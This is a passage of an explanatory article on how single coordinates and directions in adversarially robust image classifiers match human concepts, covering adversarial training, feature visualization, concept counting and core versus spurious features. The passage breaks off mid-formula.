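# Human concepts as directions in the feature space of robust image classifiers, and generating class images by moving along them

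## What are a robust classifier and a direction in its feature space?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "turtle". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations. Their numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. A robust classifier is a network trained to give the right label even after someone has slightly altered the picture in the way most likely to cause a mistake.

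Engineers developed this training mainly for security, but in 2018 and 2019 researchers began to report a side effect. Adjusting a picture to raise a single number deep inside a robust classifier often adds something a person can name, such as stripes. Adjusting it to raise the score for a class may make an object of that class appear. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure mostly produces faint noise.

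### From pixels to a label

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, x, with one entry for each colour channel at each pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this work, has 150,528 entries, usually scaled between 0 and 1. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), describes the network as a sequence of layers, each computing its output from the outputs of earlier ones. The last layer produces one score per class. An operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

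The layer that matters here is the one just before the last. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, call its vector of activations the representation, R(x). It is far shorter than the picture. In ResNet-50, the network behind much of the early work, it has 2,048 entries. After that point the arithmetic is linear, so the score of class c is

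s_c(x) = w_c · R(x) + b_c

where w_c is a list of weights, one per entry of R(x), and b_c is a constant. A classifier therefore splits into a complicated part, which turns pixels into features, and a simple part, which takes weighted sums of those features.

Each entry of R(x) is called a coordinate, a unit or a neuron. A direction is any list of weights v with as many entries as R(x), and v · R(x) measures how far the representation extends along it. The simplest direction is a single coordinate, where v has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. The weights w_c form the class direction of class c.

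Ordinary training rewards correct labels, so the entries of R(x) can encode any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the label. They need not encode properties that people recognise, such as fur, wheels or a beak, although researchers have long hoped they would.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The discovery of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, showed how foreign those patterns can be. Mądry's lecture slides *Machine Learning* show a well-known case in which a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. When a particular pattern is multiplied by 0.005 and added to the photograph, the network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person still sees the same pig.

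An adversarial perturbation looks like random noise, but it is a worst case computed for one picture and one network. Standard networks tolerate random noise well, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that it usually takes noise of very large variance to change the answer. The boundary between two labels is far from a photograph in most directions but very close in a few, and the attacker looks for those few.

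Finding them is easy because the network is differentiable. Training already relies on this. Let L(θ; x, y) be the loss, a number that is large when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability. Standard training solves

min over θ of E[ L(θ; x, y) ]

where E is the average over labelled pictures. It does so by computing how the loss changes with each weight and nudging the weights downhill. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and nudges the pixels uphill.

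Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the picture and ε is the budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause by changing x within this budget, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights, to keep that loss low. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's entries. Much of the literature instead uses the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each entry, typically to 4/255, or four brightness levels out of 255.

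Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps its name even when the steps go uphill. One step of it reads

δ ← Π( δ + α g / ‖g‖₂ )

The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture at the current point x + δ. Dividing g by its length leaves only its direction, so every step has the same size α. The projection Π shrinks the new δ back to length ε if it is longer than ε, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Engstrom and colleagues used a budget of 3.0 and, for each training picture, took seven steps of size 0.5 from a random starting perturbation. They then updated the network's weights on the altered pictures with their original labels.

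A budget of 3.0 is small. An attacker could use it to change each of the 150,528 entries by about 0.008 (two brightness levels), or to change just nine entries from 0 to 1.

Adversarial training is slow because every weight update requires several extra passes through the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. It also aims at a narrow guarantee. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that the training makes a classifier's answers stable under norm-bounded changes to natural images, which is different from separating categories where people do.

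### Moving an image along a direction

The gradient method used to attack classifiers can also generate images if v · R(x), for some direction v, replaces the loss. Gradient steps then change the image x to increase this value. The network's weights stay fixed, and the representation R(x) changes only because the image does.

Which pixels change is a matter of the chain rule. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the representation, a table with one row per coordinate and one column per picture entry, whose entries give the rate at which each coordinate rises as each picture entry rises. Then

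gradient of v · R(x) with respect to x = J(x)ᵀ v

The formula is the same whether v is a single coordinate, a class direction or any other combination. For a single coordinate, it gives one row of J(x). For a class direction, it gives the sum of all the rows, weighted by w_c, and the constant b_c drops out. Some procedures raise the logarithm of a class's probability instead of its score. For these, v is w_c minus the average of all the class directions, weighted by their current probabilities, so raising one class also lowers its rivals.

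A toy network with three pixels and two coordinates makes the mechanics visible. Let R(x) = Wx, where the rows of W are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and let the class direction be v = (2, 1) with no constant. Start from a blank picture, x = (0, 0, 0), where both coordinates and the class score are 0. The Jacobian is just W, so the gradient is

2 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, −1) = (2, 1, 3)

A step of 0.1 times this gradient produces the picture (0.2, 0.1, 0.3). Its first feature coordinate is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and its second is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The class score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.2) = 1.4.

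The score has gone up, but the second coordinate has gone down even though its weight in the class direction is positive. This happens because brightening the third pixel raises the first coordinate strongly and lowers the second. The first coordinate has a larger weight, so brightening that pixel increases the score overall. In general, a small step of size η along the gradient changes the representation by about η J(x)J(x)ᵀv, which need not point along v. If the step is small enough, the component along v cannot decrease, but other coordinates may increase or decrease.

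In the toy case, the picture change (1, 1.5, 0.5) moves the representation exactly along v, turning R into (2, 1). It raises the score by about 2.7 per unit of change to the picture, compared with 3.7 for the gradient. Gradient steps raise the score fastest for a given change in pixels, but they also change any other features that those pixel changes affect. An experiment described as "turning up one feature" may therefore change others too.

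Long walks need many such steps, with the Jacobian recomputed at each point, because a real network is not linear. To maximise a coordinate, Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps of size 1 and set the allowed radius to 1,000. Two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with entries between 0 and 1 can be at most about 388 apart, so the radius imposed no real limit. The algorithm is the same as in training, but the walk may go far outside the small neighbourhood on which the network was trained to be stable, so it is surprising that recognisable images appear there.

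All of this arithmetic applies to both standard and robust networks. Adversarial training changes J(x), and therefore the pixel pattern that corresponds to a given direction.

### The models and how robust they are

Most of the early pictures came from ResNet-50 networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. Engstrom and colleagues trained them on two datasets. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Restricted ImageNet keeps some of those classes and merges them into nine groups: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They used the smaller set for their main results because robust training on all of ImageNet was hard and took a lot of computation. Of the 203 original classes in the smaller set, 118 are kinds of dog, which may affect what the features learned from it represent.

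The table gives accuracy on unmodified test pictures and on pictures attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. The last two rows come from *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026), in which Yin, Zhang and colleagues trained a newer architecture, ConvNeXt-L, both to classify robustly and to generate images.

| Dataset | Model | Unmodified | Under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
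| Restricted ImageNet | Standard ResNet-50 | 98.01% | 4.74% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Restricted ImageNet | Robust ResNet-50, 2019 | 92.39% | 81.91% | PGD, 20 steps |
| ImageNet | Standard ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.13% | PGD, 20 steps |
| ImageNet | Robust ResNet-50, 2019 | 57.90% | 35.16% | PGD, 20 steps |
| ImageNet | Robust ResNet-50, 2020 | 64.91% | 39.96% | AutoAttack |
| ImageNet | Robust ConvNeXt-L, 2026 | 75.78% | 56.40% | AutoAttack |

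Standard networks lose most of their accuracy under attack. Robust networks hold up much better, but they are less accurate on ordinary pictures, by under 6 points on the nine easy groups and by 18 points on full ImageNet. The robust ImageNet classifier of 2019, whose features people admired, was mediocre at classification and mislabelled two in five ordinary photographs.

If PGD fails to find a damaging change, one may still exist, so these figures for accuracy under attack are upper bounds. Engstrom and colleagues repeated their test with 100 steps and found little difference. AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, is more demanding, so the gap between the 2019 and 2026 models is probably somewhat wider than the table suggests.

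The numbers are higher still under the more common ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entry dates from 2024. The best ImageNet model there reaches 62.12% under AutoAttack and 78.80% on unmodified pictures. Across the 30 ImageNet models, robust training lowered accuracy on unmodified pictures by an average of 8.52 points compared with a standard network of the same architecture. Wang and colleagues got better results through larger scale. Their network of about a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion images, reached 71.0% under attack and 83.9% without.

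These percentages do not transfer from one kind of change to another. Yin and colleagues started from a ConvNeXt-L that others had trained against ℓ∞ changes. It scored 78.25% on unmodified pictures but only 33.38% against ℓ2 changes of size 3.0, which is lower than the much smaller ResNet-50 of 2020. A description of a classifier as robust is therefore incomplete unless it gives the norm and maximum size of the changes.

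### Two scores for generated images

Papers on this topic often use two automatic scores to judge the pictures a classifier produces. Both scores rely on a separate reference network, usually one called Inception.

The Inception Score runs that network on each generated picture and looks at the label probabilities. It is the exponential of the average divergence between the probabilities for one picture and the average probabilities over all pictures:

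IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is high when each picture gets a confident label and the labels vary across the set. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from 1, when every picture gets the same label probabilities, to 1,000, when confident labels are spread evenly over the classes. The calculation doesn't use real photographs, and a generator that repeated one convincing picture per class could get the maximum score.

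The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does make the comparison with real photographs. It passes real and generated pictures through the reference network, collects the features from a late layer, and summarises each set by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr( Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and a generator with little variety scores badly because its covariance is wrong.

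FID is a safer measure than the Inception Score for images made by increasing a classifier's score. This process directly increases the classifier's confidence, which is one of the two things that raise the Inception Score. Yin and colleagues suspect that this effect inflated the Inception Score of their own ConvNeXt-L, which is 310.2, compared with 278.2 for DiT-XL/2-G, a dedicated image generator. DiT-XL/2-G has the better FID, 2.27 against 3.29.

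## What appears when a single coordinate is pushed up?

Feature visualization means changing an image until one coordinate of its representation is very large, then looking at the result. Researchers had done this with standard networks for years, but they needed extra techniques to keep the images from turning into noise. Engstrom and colleagues used plain gradient steps on a robust network, without those techniques.

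### The experiment

Let x₀ be the seed and R(x)_i the value of coordinate i. The procedure looks for

x′ = x₀ + argmax over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1000 of R(x₀ + δ)_i

The objective has no other term, so it does not reward smooth edges, natural colours or resemblance to a photograph. The seed is a random photograph or random noise.

The 200 gradient steps, each of length 1, can move the picture up to a distance of 200. If that distance were spread evenly, every entry would change by about 0.52, which is about half the range from black to white. The attacker's budget in training, spread the same way, would change every entry by 0.008.

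In the robust network, pushing up a given coordinate produced the same recognisable pattern from different seeds, whether photographs or noise. Engstrom and colleagues show the results in a grid, where each row starts with a seed and each column corresponds to one coordinate. Their main grid comes from the network trained on nine animal groups, and they report nearly identical results for all of ImageNet.

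Because the same pattern appears from different seeds, it can't simply be left over from the starting picture. But the walk ends so far from where it began that ordinary photographs might raise the coordinate for a different reason. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues took two coordinates at random, maximized each from a plain gray picture, and compared the result with the three test photographs that had the highest values of that coordinate and the three that had the lowest. The photographs with the highest values contained the concept shown in the visualization.

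This second check involves no gradient steps on the photographs, so artefacts of the walk cannot affect it. But it is weak evidence, because three photographs are a tiny part of a test set of about ten thousand, and the coordinate might respond to something else across the rest of its range.

### Where the names come from

The network supplies only a number for each coordinate, and people chose the names after looking at the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues name two coordinates "stripes" and "red limbs" in their paper. Their companion blog post, *Robustness Beyond Security*, shows a few random coordinates and suggests "flowers" for one and "anemone" for another, adding that the test photographs with the highest values on these coordinates fit the names. The slides for Mądry's talk *Are All Features Created Equal?* label coordinate 444 "long fish" and coordinate 939 "insect legs", and show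 each beside the photographs that activate it most and least.

These names are more specific than the training labels. The nine groups include "fish" and "insect", but no label distinguishes long fish from round ones or marks insect legs, flowers or anemones. If the blog post used the same nine-group network as the paper's main figures, the flower and anemone coordinates probably arose because insects sit on flowers and anemone fish live among anemones, so the surroundings help predict the label.

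Naming a picture after seeing it is an easy test to pass. A viewer who sees orange tendrils can choose a word without having predicted anything, and a second viewer might choose a different one. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021) later asked crowd workers to describe visualizations from a robust ImageNet network. One coordinate drew similar answers, including "plant", "colorful flowers" and "leafy greens". Answers for another included "tube or human", "glowing faces", "monkey-like" and "square face", even though it was among those the workers had found easy to describe.

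In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues drew their seeds at random but used both random and hand-picked coordinates, which their appendix shows in separate figures. The random coordinates are better evidence, since a search through all 2,048 could turn up a few attractive pictures by luck. But the pictures cover only a small share of the coordinates, and nobody scored them. The experiment therefore establishes that nameable coordinates exist and are not hard to find in this network, but estimating how many there are required later systematic counts.

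### Adding a feature to a photograph

A full walk of 200 steps can overwrite the photograph it started from. If the walk ends earlier, the new feature is present and the original object is still there. Engstrom and colleagues call this feature manipulation, and their rule is to stop as soon as

R(x)_i > R(x)_j for every other coordinate j

Suppose a photograph of a dog has a largest coordinate of 2.0 and a "stripes" coordinate of 0, and each step raises stripes by 0.25 and lowers the largest coordinate by 0.05. After six steps, stripes is 1.5 and the other coordinate is 1.7, so the walk continues. After seven, they are 1.75 and 1.65, and the walk stops because stripes is now larger. The original largest coordinate has kept more than four fifths of its value, which is roughly why one would expect the dog to remain visible.

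The paper calls the rule a heuristic. One weakness is that it compares raw values, although coordinates may differ in their usual size. In the network that Singla and colleagues studied, the values that best separated a classifier's errors from its successes ranged from 0.06, for a coordinate they named "pinkish animal", to 2.9, for "crab tentacles". A coordinate that is normally small would need an unusually large increase to exceed all the others. The rule also allows the other coordinates to change.

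The results still look plausible. Engstrom and colleagues added stripes to random photographs by raising one coordinate, and red limbs by raising another. They chose one coordinate deliberately and the other at random. The companion post reports that the stripes appear mostly on animals rather than the background.

This placement is surprising because each coordinate of a ResNet-50's representation is the average of a grid of local responses, one for each region of the picture. Equally strong responses in two regions count equally, so stripes in the sky could in principle raise the coordinate as much as stripes on a flank. But the gradient depends on what the picture already contains, and in these photographs it evidently changed the animals more than their surroundings.

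For some purposes a person wants to decide the location. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned feature addition into a painting tool. The user marks a region with a mask m, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and picks a coordinate f. Gradient steps then solve

x_I = argmax over x′ of R(x′)_f − λ_P ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying by 1 − m removes every change inside the region, so the second term measures only how much the rest of the picture has changed. The number λ_P sets how heavily that change is penalized.

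The penalty uses the length of the change to the outside pixels, not its square, so its gradient does not shrink as the change gets smaller. If the norm is ℓ2, this gradient has a constant length of λ_P. A small change to the outside pixels then improves the objective only if the gradient of the coordinate with respect to those pixels is longer than λ_P. When λ_P is large enough, the best nearby solution leaves the outside pixels unchanged, although finite steps will make them jitter a little.

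Santurkar and colleagues painted features such as grass and sky one after another, starting each round from the previous result. Their blog post, also titled *Robustness Beyond Security*, mentions grass and stripes. A person chose both the feature and a sensible place for it, so a convincing patch of grass at the bottom of a scene is partly that person's work.

Raising a coordinate can also help to examine a classifier's mistake. Coordinate i contributes w_c,i R(x)_i to the score of class c. For a misclassified photograph, Engstrom and colleagues found the coordinate that contributed most to the wrong class, then changed the photograph to raise it. In one case a bug turned into a dog's eye, and in another an empty part of the picture became a dog's face. These changes indicate which part of the photograph the wrong answer was most sensitive to, but Engstrom and colleagues warn that this local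 sensitivity need not be the cause of the error.

### A coordinate for water

Water is a natural example of a feature to add to a scene, but the documented case comes from a different source than stripes and grass. Singla and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to describe the errors of other classifiers. They list a coordinate named "water" among the features that matter for photographs of maillots (one-piece swimsuits). Its exact index is uncertain because their table gives 1364 and the picture's caption gives 1365.

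A standard network mislabelled maillot photographs more often when their water coordinate was high. It mislabelled 65.9% of all maillot photographs in the training set and 75.6% of those with a water coordinate above 0.7066.

To name a coordinate, Singla and colleagues combined three kinds of picture, starting with the photographs that activate it most. These are often ambiguous. In one example, the top photographs all contained sky, water and ground, and any of the three could have caused the activation, so a name such as "water" needs care.

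They then added heatmaps. The coordinate is an average over a grid, so they rescaled the grid's values to lie between 0 and 1 and stretched the grid over the photograph. In the ambiguous example, the heatmaps highlighted the ground.

Heatmaps can be ambiguous too. For a coordinate whose top photographs showed monkeys, the bright area was on the body in one picture, the tail in another and the face in a third. So the researchers also raised the coordinate by gradient steps, following Engstrom and colleagues, and called the result a feature attack. The limbs and tail grew more prominent, against a green background. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) applied the same method to a robust ResNet-50. In a similar case there, the heatmaps covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack strengthened the wires.

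A feature attack is in one respect an easier test than the original experiment. It starts from the photographs that already activate the coordinate most, so it exaggerates something present, while Engstrom and colleagues started from random photographs and noise. It also runs longer, for 500 steps of size 1. The evidence for the water coordinate comes from a feature attack, so it supports the claim that a robust network can have a coordinate that researchers recognise as water, but not that raising this coordinate adds water to an arbitrary scene.

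### The same steps on a standard network

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same procedure on a standard ResNet-50. It easily found pictures with a very large value of the chosen coordinate, but they tended to look meaningless. Many resembled the seed, and others contained hard-to-discern abstract patterns. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, because the architecture, data and visualization method were the same and only the training differed. The appendix also includes a standard VGG16, an older architecture with a reputation for better visualizations, again without regularization.

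Earlier researchers had met the same problem and dealt with it by regularization, which means steering the search toward pictures that look natural. Some shifted or rotated the picture at random between steps. Others restricted the search to a limited family of pictures, or smoothed the picture or its gradients. One general form of the idea is to maximise

R(x)_i − λ P(x)

where P(x) is large for pictures that the designer considers unnatural and λ sets how much this matters.

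Regularization makes the result harder to interpret. Clean contours in the final picture may appear because coordinate i responds to contours or because P penalises everything else. As λ grows, the picture depends more on P and less on the network, until every coordinate would produce the same natural-looking picture. Regularization can also hide fine patterns that a coordinate depends on. For example, a coordinate may respond to a row of pixels through the weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. Shifting the row by one pixel reverses every sign. If the procedure averages the gradient over the original and shifted positions, the two cancel, and the visualization contains no trace of the pattern.

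Engstrom and colleagues make both complaints. They also argue that regularization does not solve the original problem, because it makes the pictures more attractive without making it possible to name what they show. They cite *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article in which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied several such techniques to GoogLeNet, a standard network. The article says of the network's representation layer: "Neurons do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas". Engstrom and colleagues also present their own regularized pictures of the first four coordinates of VGG16, made with random shifts and rotations. They judge these better than the unregularized ones but still far less recognisable than those from the robust network.

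That last comparison is weaker than the first. The regularized examples come from GoogLeNet and VGG16, while the robust network is a ResNet-50, so the architecture differs as well as the training. The researchers also judged the images by eye. However, they chose VGG16 because it gave the best images among the modern architectures they tried, and they used its first four coordinates, so they could not pick bad ones.

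In the slides of another talk, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry concludes that manipulations without priors, regularization or post-processing are "fully faithful to the model". This fairly describes the drawing stage, but adversarial training itself imposes a preference about features, and Engstrom and colleagues describe it this way in the title of their paper. The preference is now in the network's weights instead of the visualization. A clear picture from a robust network is therefore good evidence about that network but weak evidence about a standard one trained on the same photographs. When Singla and colleagues use robust features to describe a standard network's errors, they say that the features can be treated as attributes of the data and need not be part of what the standard network computes.

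### A replication with cheaper training

Few groups would have had the computing power to study the effect if it needed the full seven-step attack at every update. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried a one-step version on the same nine animal groups, again with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 3.0. They took a single PGD step of size 4.5 from a random starting perturbation for each training picture. Training took 39.8 hours on two graphics processors, compared with an estimated 127.5 hours with seven steps and 17.7 hours with no attack.

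They then maximised a few randomly sampled coordinates, starting from both photographs and noise. The one-step network produced distinct patterns that mostly made sense to a human viewer, though they were "slightly less complex" than those from seven-step training. The standard network's patterns looked like noise.

This adds a newly trained set of weights and a different training recipe, with coordinates drawn at random. It is only partly independent, because Goodwin and colleagues used the original group's software library and, for these photographs, a seven-step network that Engstrom and colleagues had already trained. Like the original group, they judged the pictures by eye. The one-step network was less robust to large perturbations, which might explain its simpler patterns, but comparing a single pair of networks can't rule out ordinary variation between training runs.

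## How many coordinates match a human concept, and is it the right concept?

The pictures published in 2019 didn't establish how many coordinates people can name or whether the names are right. A year later, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote that the closeness of robust representations to human intuition still needed confirmation. Confirming it requires a score that doesn't depend on one viewer's impression, applied to standard networks as well because they also contain human concepts.

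### Stripes without robustness

Before anyone had visualized a robust network, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) showed how to find a direction for stripes by starting from the concept rather than the network. An analyst gathers photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary.

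This vector is a direction v in the sense used earlier, and it usually combines many coordinates. To find out whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", the analyst computes how fast the zebra score rises when the activations move a little along v:

S = v · (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations)

A positive S means that moving along the stripes direction makes "zebra" more likely. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version in which the analyst averages S over all the images that the network labels as zebras, repeats this with random images in place of the concept, and compares the two with a t-test.

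The comparison with random images matters because even two random groups of photographs would produce a vector, though a meaningless one. Groups are easy to separate in a space with many dimensions. In a layer with 2,048 entries, a flat surface can separate almost any two groups if they contain no more than 2,049 photographs in total.

In the last feature layer, the class score is w_c · R(x) + b_c, so its gradient is w_c and S equals w_c · v for every photograph. Moving along v therefore either raises the zebra score for all photographs or lowers it for all of them. S can differ between zebra photographs only at earlier layers.

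Kim and colleagues' method finds concepts in standard networks, so concept directions do not depend on robust training. The stronger claim about robust networks is that a single coordinate often matches a concept, without anyone searching for the right combination, and that gradient steps on the image then make the concept appear. A concept activation vector v tests neither part of this claim, because it describes only how photographs are arranged along v and how the score would change if the activations moved, which does not require changing any image. In a standard network, v may separate striped photographs from others very well while the corresponding pixel pattern, J(x)ᵀv, looks like noise.

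### Counting units by concept

Counting the coordinates that match a human concept requires a list of concepts fixed in advance. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) uses about 1,400 concepts in six categories: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors. People outlined these concepts in a collection of images. For each unit, the method compares the active region in the unit's grid of local responses with the outlines. The score is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, stripes cover 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The method then labels the unit with its highest-scoring concept.

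*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) applied this method to standard and robust versions of three architectures. The robust versions were trained on ImageNet with the same perturbation budget and seven-step attack that Engstrom and colleagues used. In ResNet-50, the study examined 3,904 units from five layers. The last of these layers contains 2,048 of the units. Each of them outputs a grid of values whose average is one coordinate of R(x), so a little over half of the units examined correspond to coordinates of the representation.

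Robust training shifted units from objects to colors and textures. GoogLeNet had 102% more color units and 34% more texture units, but 20% fewer object units and 26% fewer part units. AlexNet had 117% more color units, 7% more texture units and 28% fewer object units. ResNet-50 changed in the same direction. Across the three networks, between 10% and 15% of the units switched to colors or textures, and the increases were often larger in the later layers.

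The objects that remained were also simpler. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. It also had many more units for simple textures such as stripes and bands, which fits the "stripes" coordinate in the 2019 pictures.

Chen and colleagues also counted how many concepts each unit detects, using a loose threshold of 0.01 on the overlap score. The average was 22.43 in the robust AlexNet and 26.07 in the standard one, and the difference was similar in ResNet-50. By this measure, robust units are somewhat more selective, but each still detects many concepts.

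In these results, robust training gives a network different human concepts rather than simply more of them, and fewer of the kind a person would use to describe a photograph, such as "dog" or "leg". This is compatible with the 2019 pictures, because Network Dissection records where a unit is active on ordinary images and uses no gradients. A unit in a standard network may be active in regions that overlap well with dogs and still produce noise when gradient steps raise its activation. Robust training may have less effect on how many units match a concept than on whether gradient steps make that concept visible.

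The concept labels often match their units only weakly. One unit in the robust AlexNet is labeled "banded" with a score of only 0.0409, which means that every other concept overlapped with it even less. Chen and colleagues switched off such units one at a time and tested the network on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Without the "banded" unit, the network's classification changed for 17 images that it had recognized by shape and 19 that it had recognized by texture. The unit helped the network recognize both the shapes and the textures of knives and bottles, so "banded" is at best a partial description of it.

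On the same images, when a network's answer matched one of the two cues, robust networks chose the shape 67% of the time on average and standard networks 25%. Robust networks thus rely more on shape, even though more of their units have texture labels. This is another reason not to infer a unit's role from its label.

Chen and colleagues also dissected a ResNet-50 that others had trained on images with altered textures, without any adversarial attack. It too had more color and texture units and fewer object units than the standard network, so the shift in categories is not unique to adversarial training.

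### Asking people about robust features

A fixed list of concepts can miss things that people would recognize. In the crowd study by Singla and colleagues, workers chose their own words, giving descriptions such as "leafy greens" and "square face". The 312 workers gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 visualizations of coordinates from a robust ResNet-50. Each visualization combined top photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks, as for the water coordinate.

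For more than 800 of the 1,200, the workers' average rating was above 3 both for how easy the feature was to describe and for how confident they were. This share, about two thirds, is probably the closest thing to a count of nameable coordinates in this early work. It isn't an estimate for the whole representation, because Singla and colleagues chose the coordinates that carried the most information about a classifier's errors, not a random sample. Ease of description also doesn't guarantee agreement, as with the "square face" coordinate.

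The workers also said which view had helped most. They chose heatmaps alone in 43% of their answers, feature attacks alone in 18%, and both together in 32%. They therefore credited the feature attacks in half of their answers and the heatmaps, which need no gradient steps on the image, in three quarters. These coordinates can be named partly because the heatmaps show where they are active in real photographs.

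In a smaller study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined features for two groups of photographs. Ten could describe the features in both groups. The other four had trouble with one group. Either a feature represented two or more concepts, such as sky and wires, or they could not see how a feature's appearance related to its activation. One practitioner noticed that the network used the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas.

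### Core and spurious features

Even when people agree on what to call a coordinate's concept, that concept may not be part of the object. For example, a coordinate may clearly represent water, which often appears with ducks but isn't part of a duck. Researchers call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to occur with the class but isn't part of the object.

*Salient ImageNet* reports a systematic attempt to sort robust coordinates in this way. Singla and Feizi took 232 ImageNet classes, chosen mainly from those on which several models were most and least accurate. For each class c they ranked the coordinates by their average contribution to the class score:

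importance of coordinate j = w_c,j × (average of R(x)_j over images that the network labels c)

Keeping the top five coordinates for each class gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a coordinate. For each pair, five crowd workers saw the five photographs with the highest activation, the heatmaps and the feature attacks, and judged whether the coordinate's focus was on the main object, a separate object or the background.

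The majority judged 1,000 pairs to be core and 160 (about 14%) to be spurious. The spurious pairs came from 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five coordinates were spurious. Spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at the top, so a search beyond the first five would probably have found more.

Singla and Feizi also checked whether these judgments, each based on only five photographs, held for more. For each spurious pair, they took the 65 photographs of the class with the highest activation, about 5% of its training images. They showed workers the top five and the bottom five of these 65 with heatmaps. In 152 of the 160 cases, the majority said that the heatmaps highlighted the same visual attribute in both sets. This is better evidence than the 2019 check, which used three photographs per coordinate, but it covers only the upper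 end of each coordinate's range within one class.

The researchers then used the heatmaps to test standard classifiers, adding noise only where a feature's heatmap was bright and measuring the loss of accuracy. They found that a standard ResNet-50 relied heavily on the surroundings to recognize drakes. It classified 95.4% of the drake photographs correctly without noise, but noise on any of the spurious regions, which included water, reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6 points.

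The maillot errors described earlier came from a related method of Singla and colleagues, called Barlow. It picks the 20 coordinates most informative about the errors for one class and trains a small decision tree on them. An engineer can read each branch of the tree as a rule. A standard ResNet-50 mislabelled 30.9% of the purses in the training set, but 41.8% of those with a low value of a coordinate for buckles. Purses with this low value made up about 47% of all purse photographs but 64% of the errors (calculated from their figures).

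A buckle is at least part of some purses, but in another case the feature was a dog collar. The classifier's "Rhodesian ridgeback" predictions were wrong 20.9% of the time overall, and 31.8% of the time when the coordinate for collars was low. Singla and colleagues stress that such rules describe correlations, so a missing collar may not be the cause of a mistake.

Using trees of depth one and grouping errors by true label, Barlow found a substantial rule for 59.6% of the classes with a standard network and 97.7% with the robust network. A rule counted as substantial if it raised the error rate by more than 10 points and covered more than 20% of the errors. One would expect the robust network's figure to be higher, because the coordinates come from a robust network.

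### A hummingbird and a bird feeder

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 coordinates for 1,000 classes, so many coordinates must serve several classes. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes single coordinates poorly suited to finding spurious features. The same coordinate can receive a label for several classes whose images look quite different, and the top five coordinates for one class often show nearly the same thing. They therefore looked for directions separately for each class.

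Their starting point is the list of contributions to one class score,

ψ(x) = w_c ⊙ R(x)

where ⊙ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. The entries of ψ(x) add up to the class score, apart from the constant b_c. Principal component analysis then finds perpendicular directions v_1, v_2 and so on, ordered by how much ψ varies along them over the class's training photographs. With ψ̄ for the average of ψ over those photographs, component l contributes

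α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ( v_l · (ψ(x) − ψ̄) )

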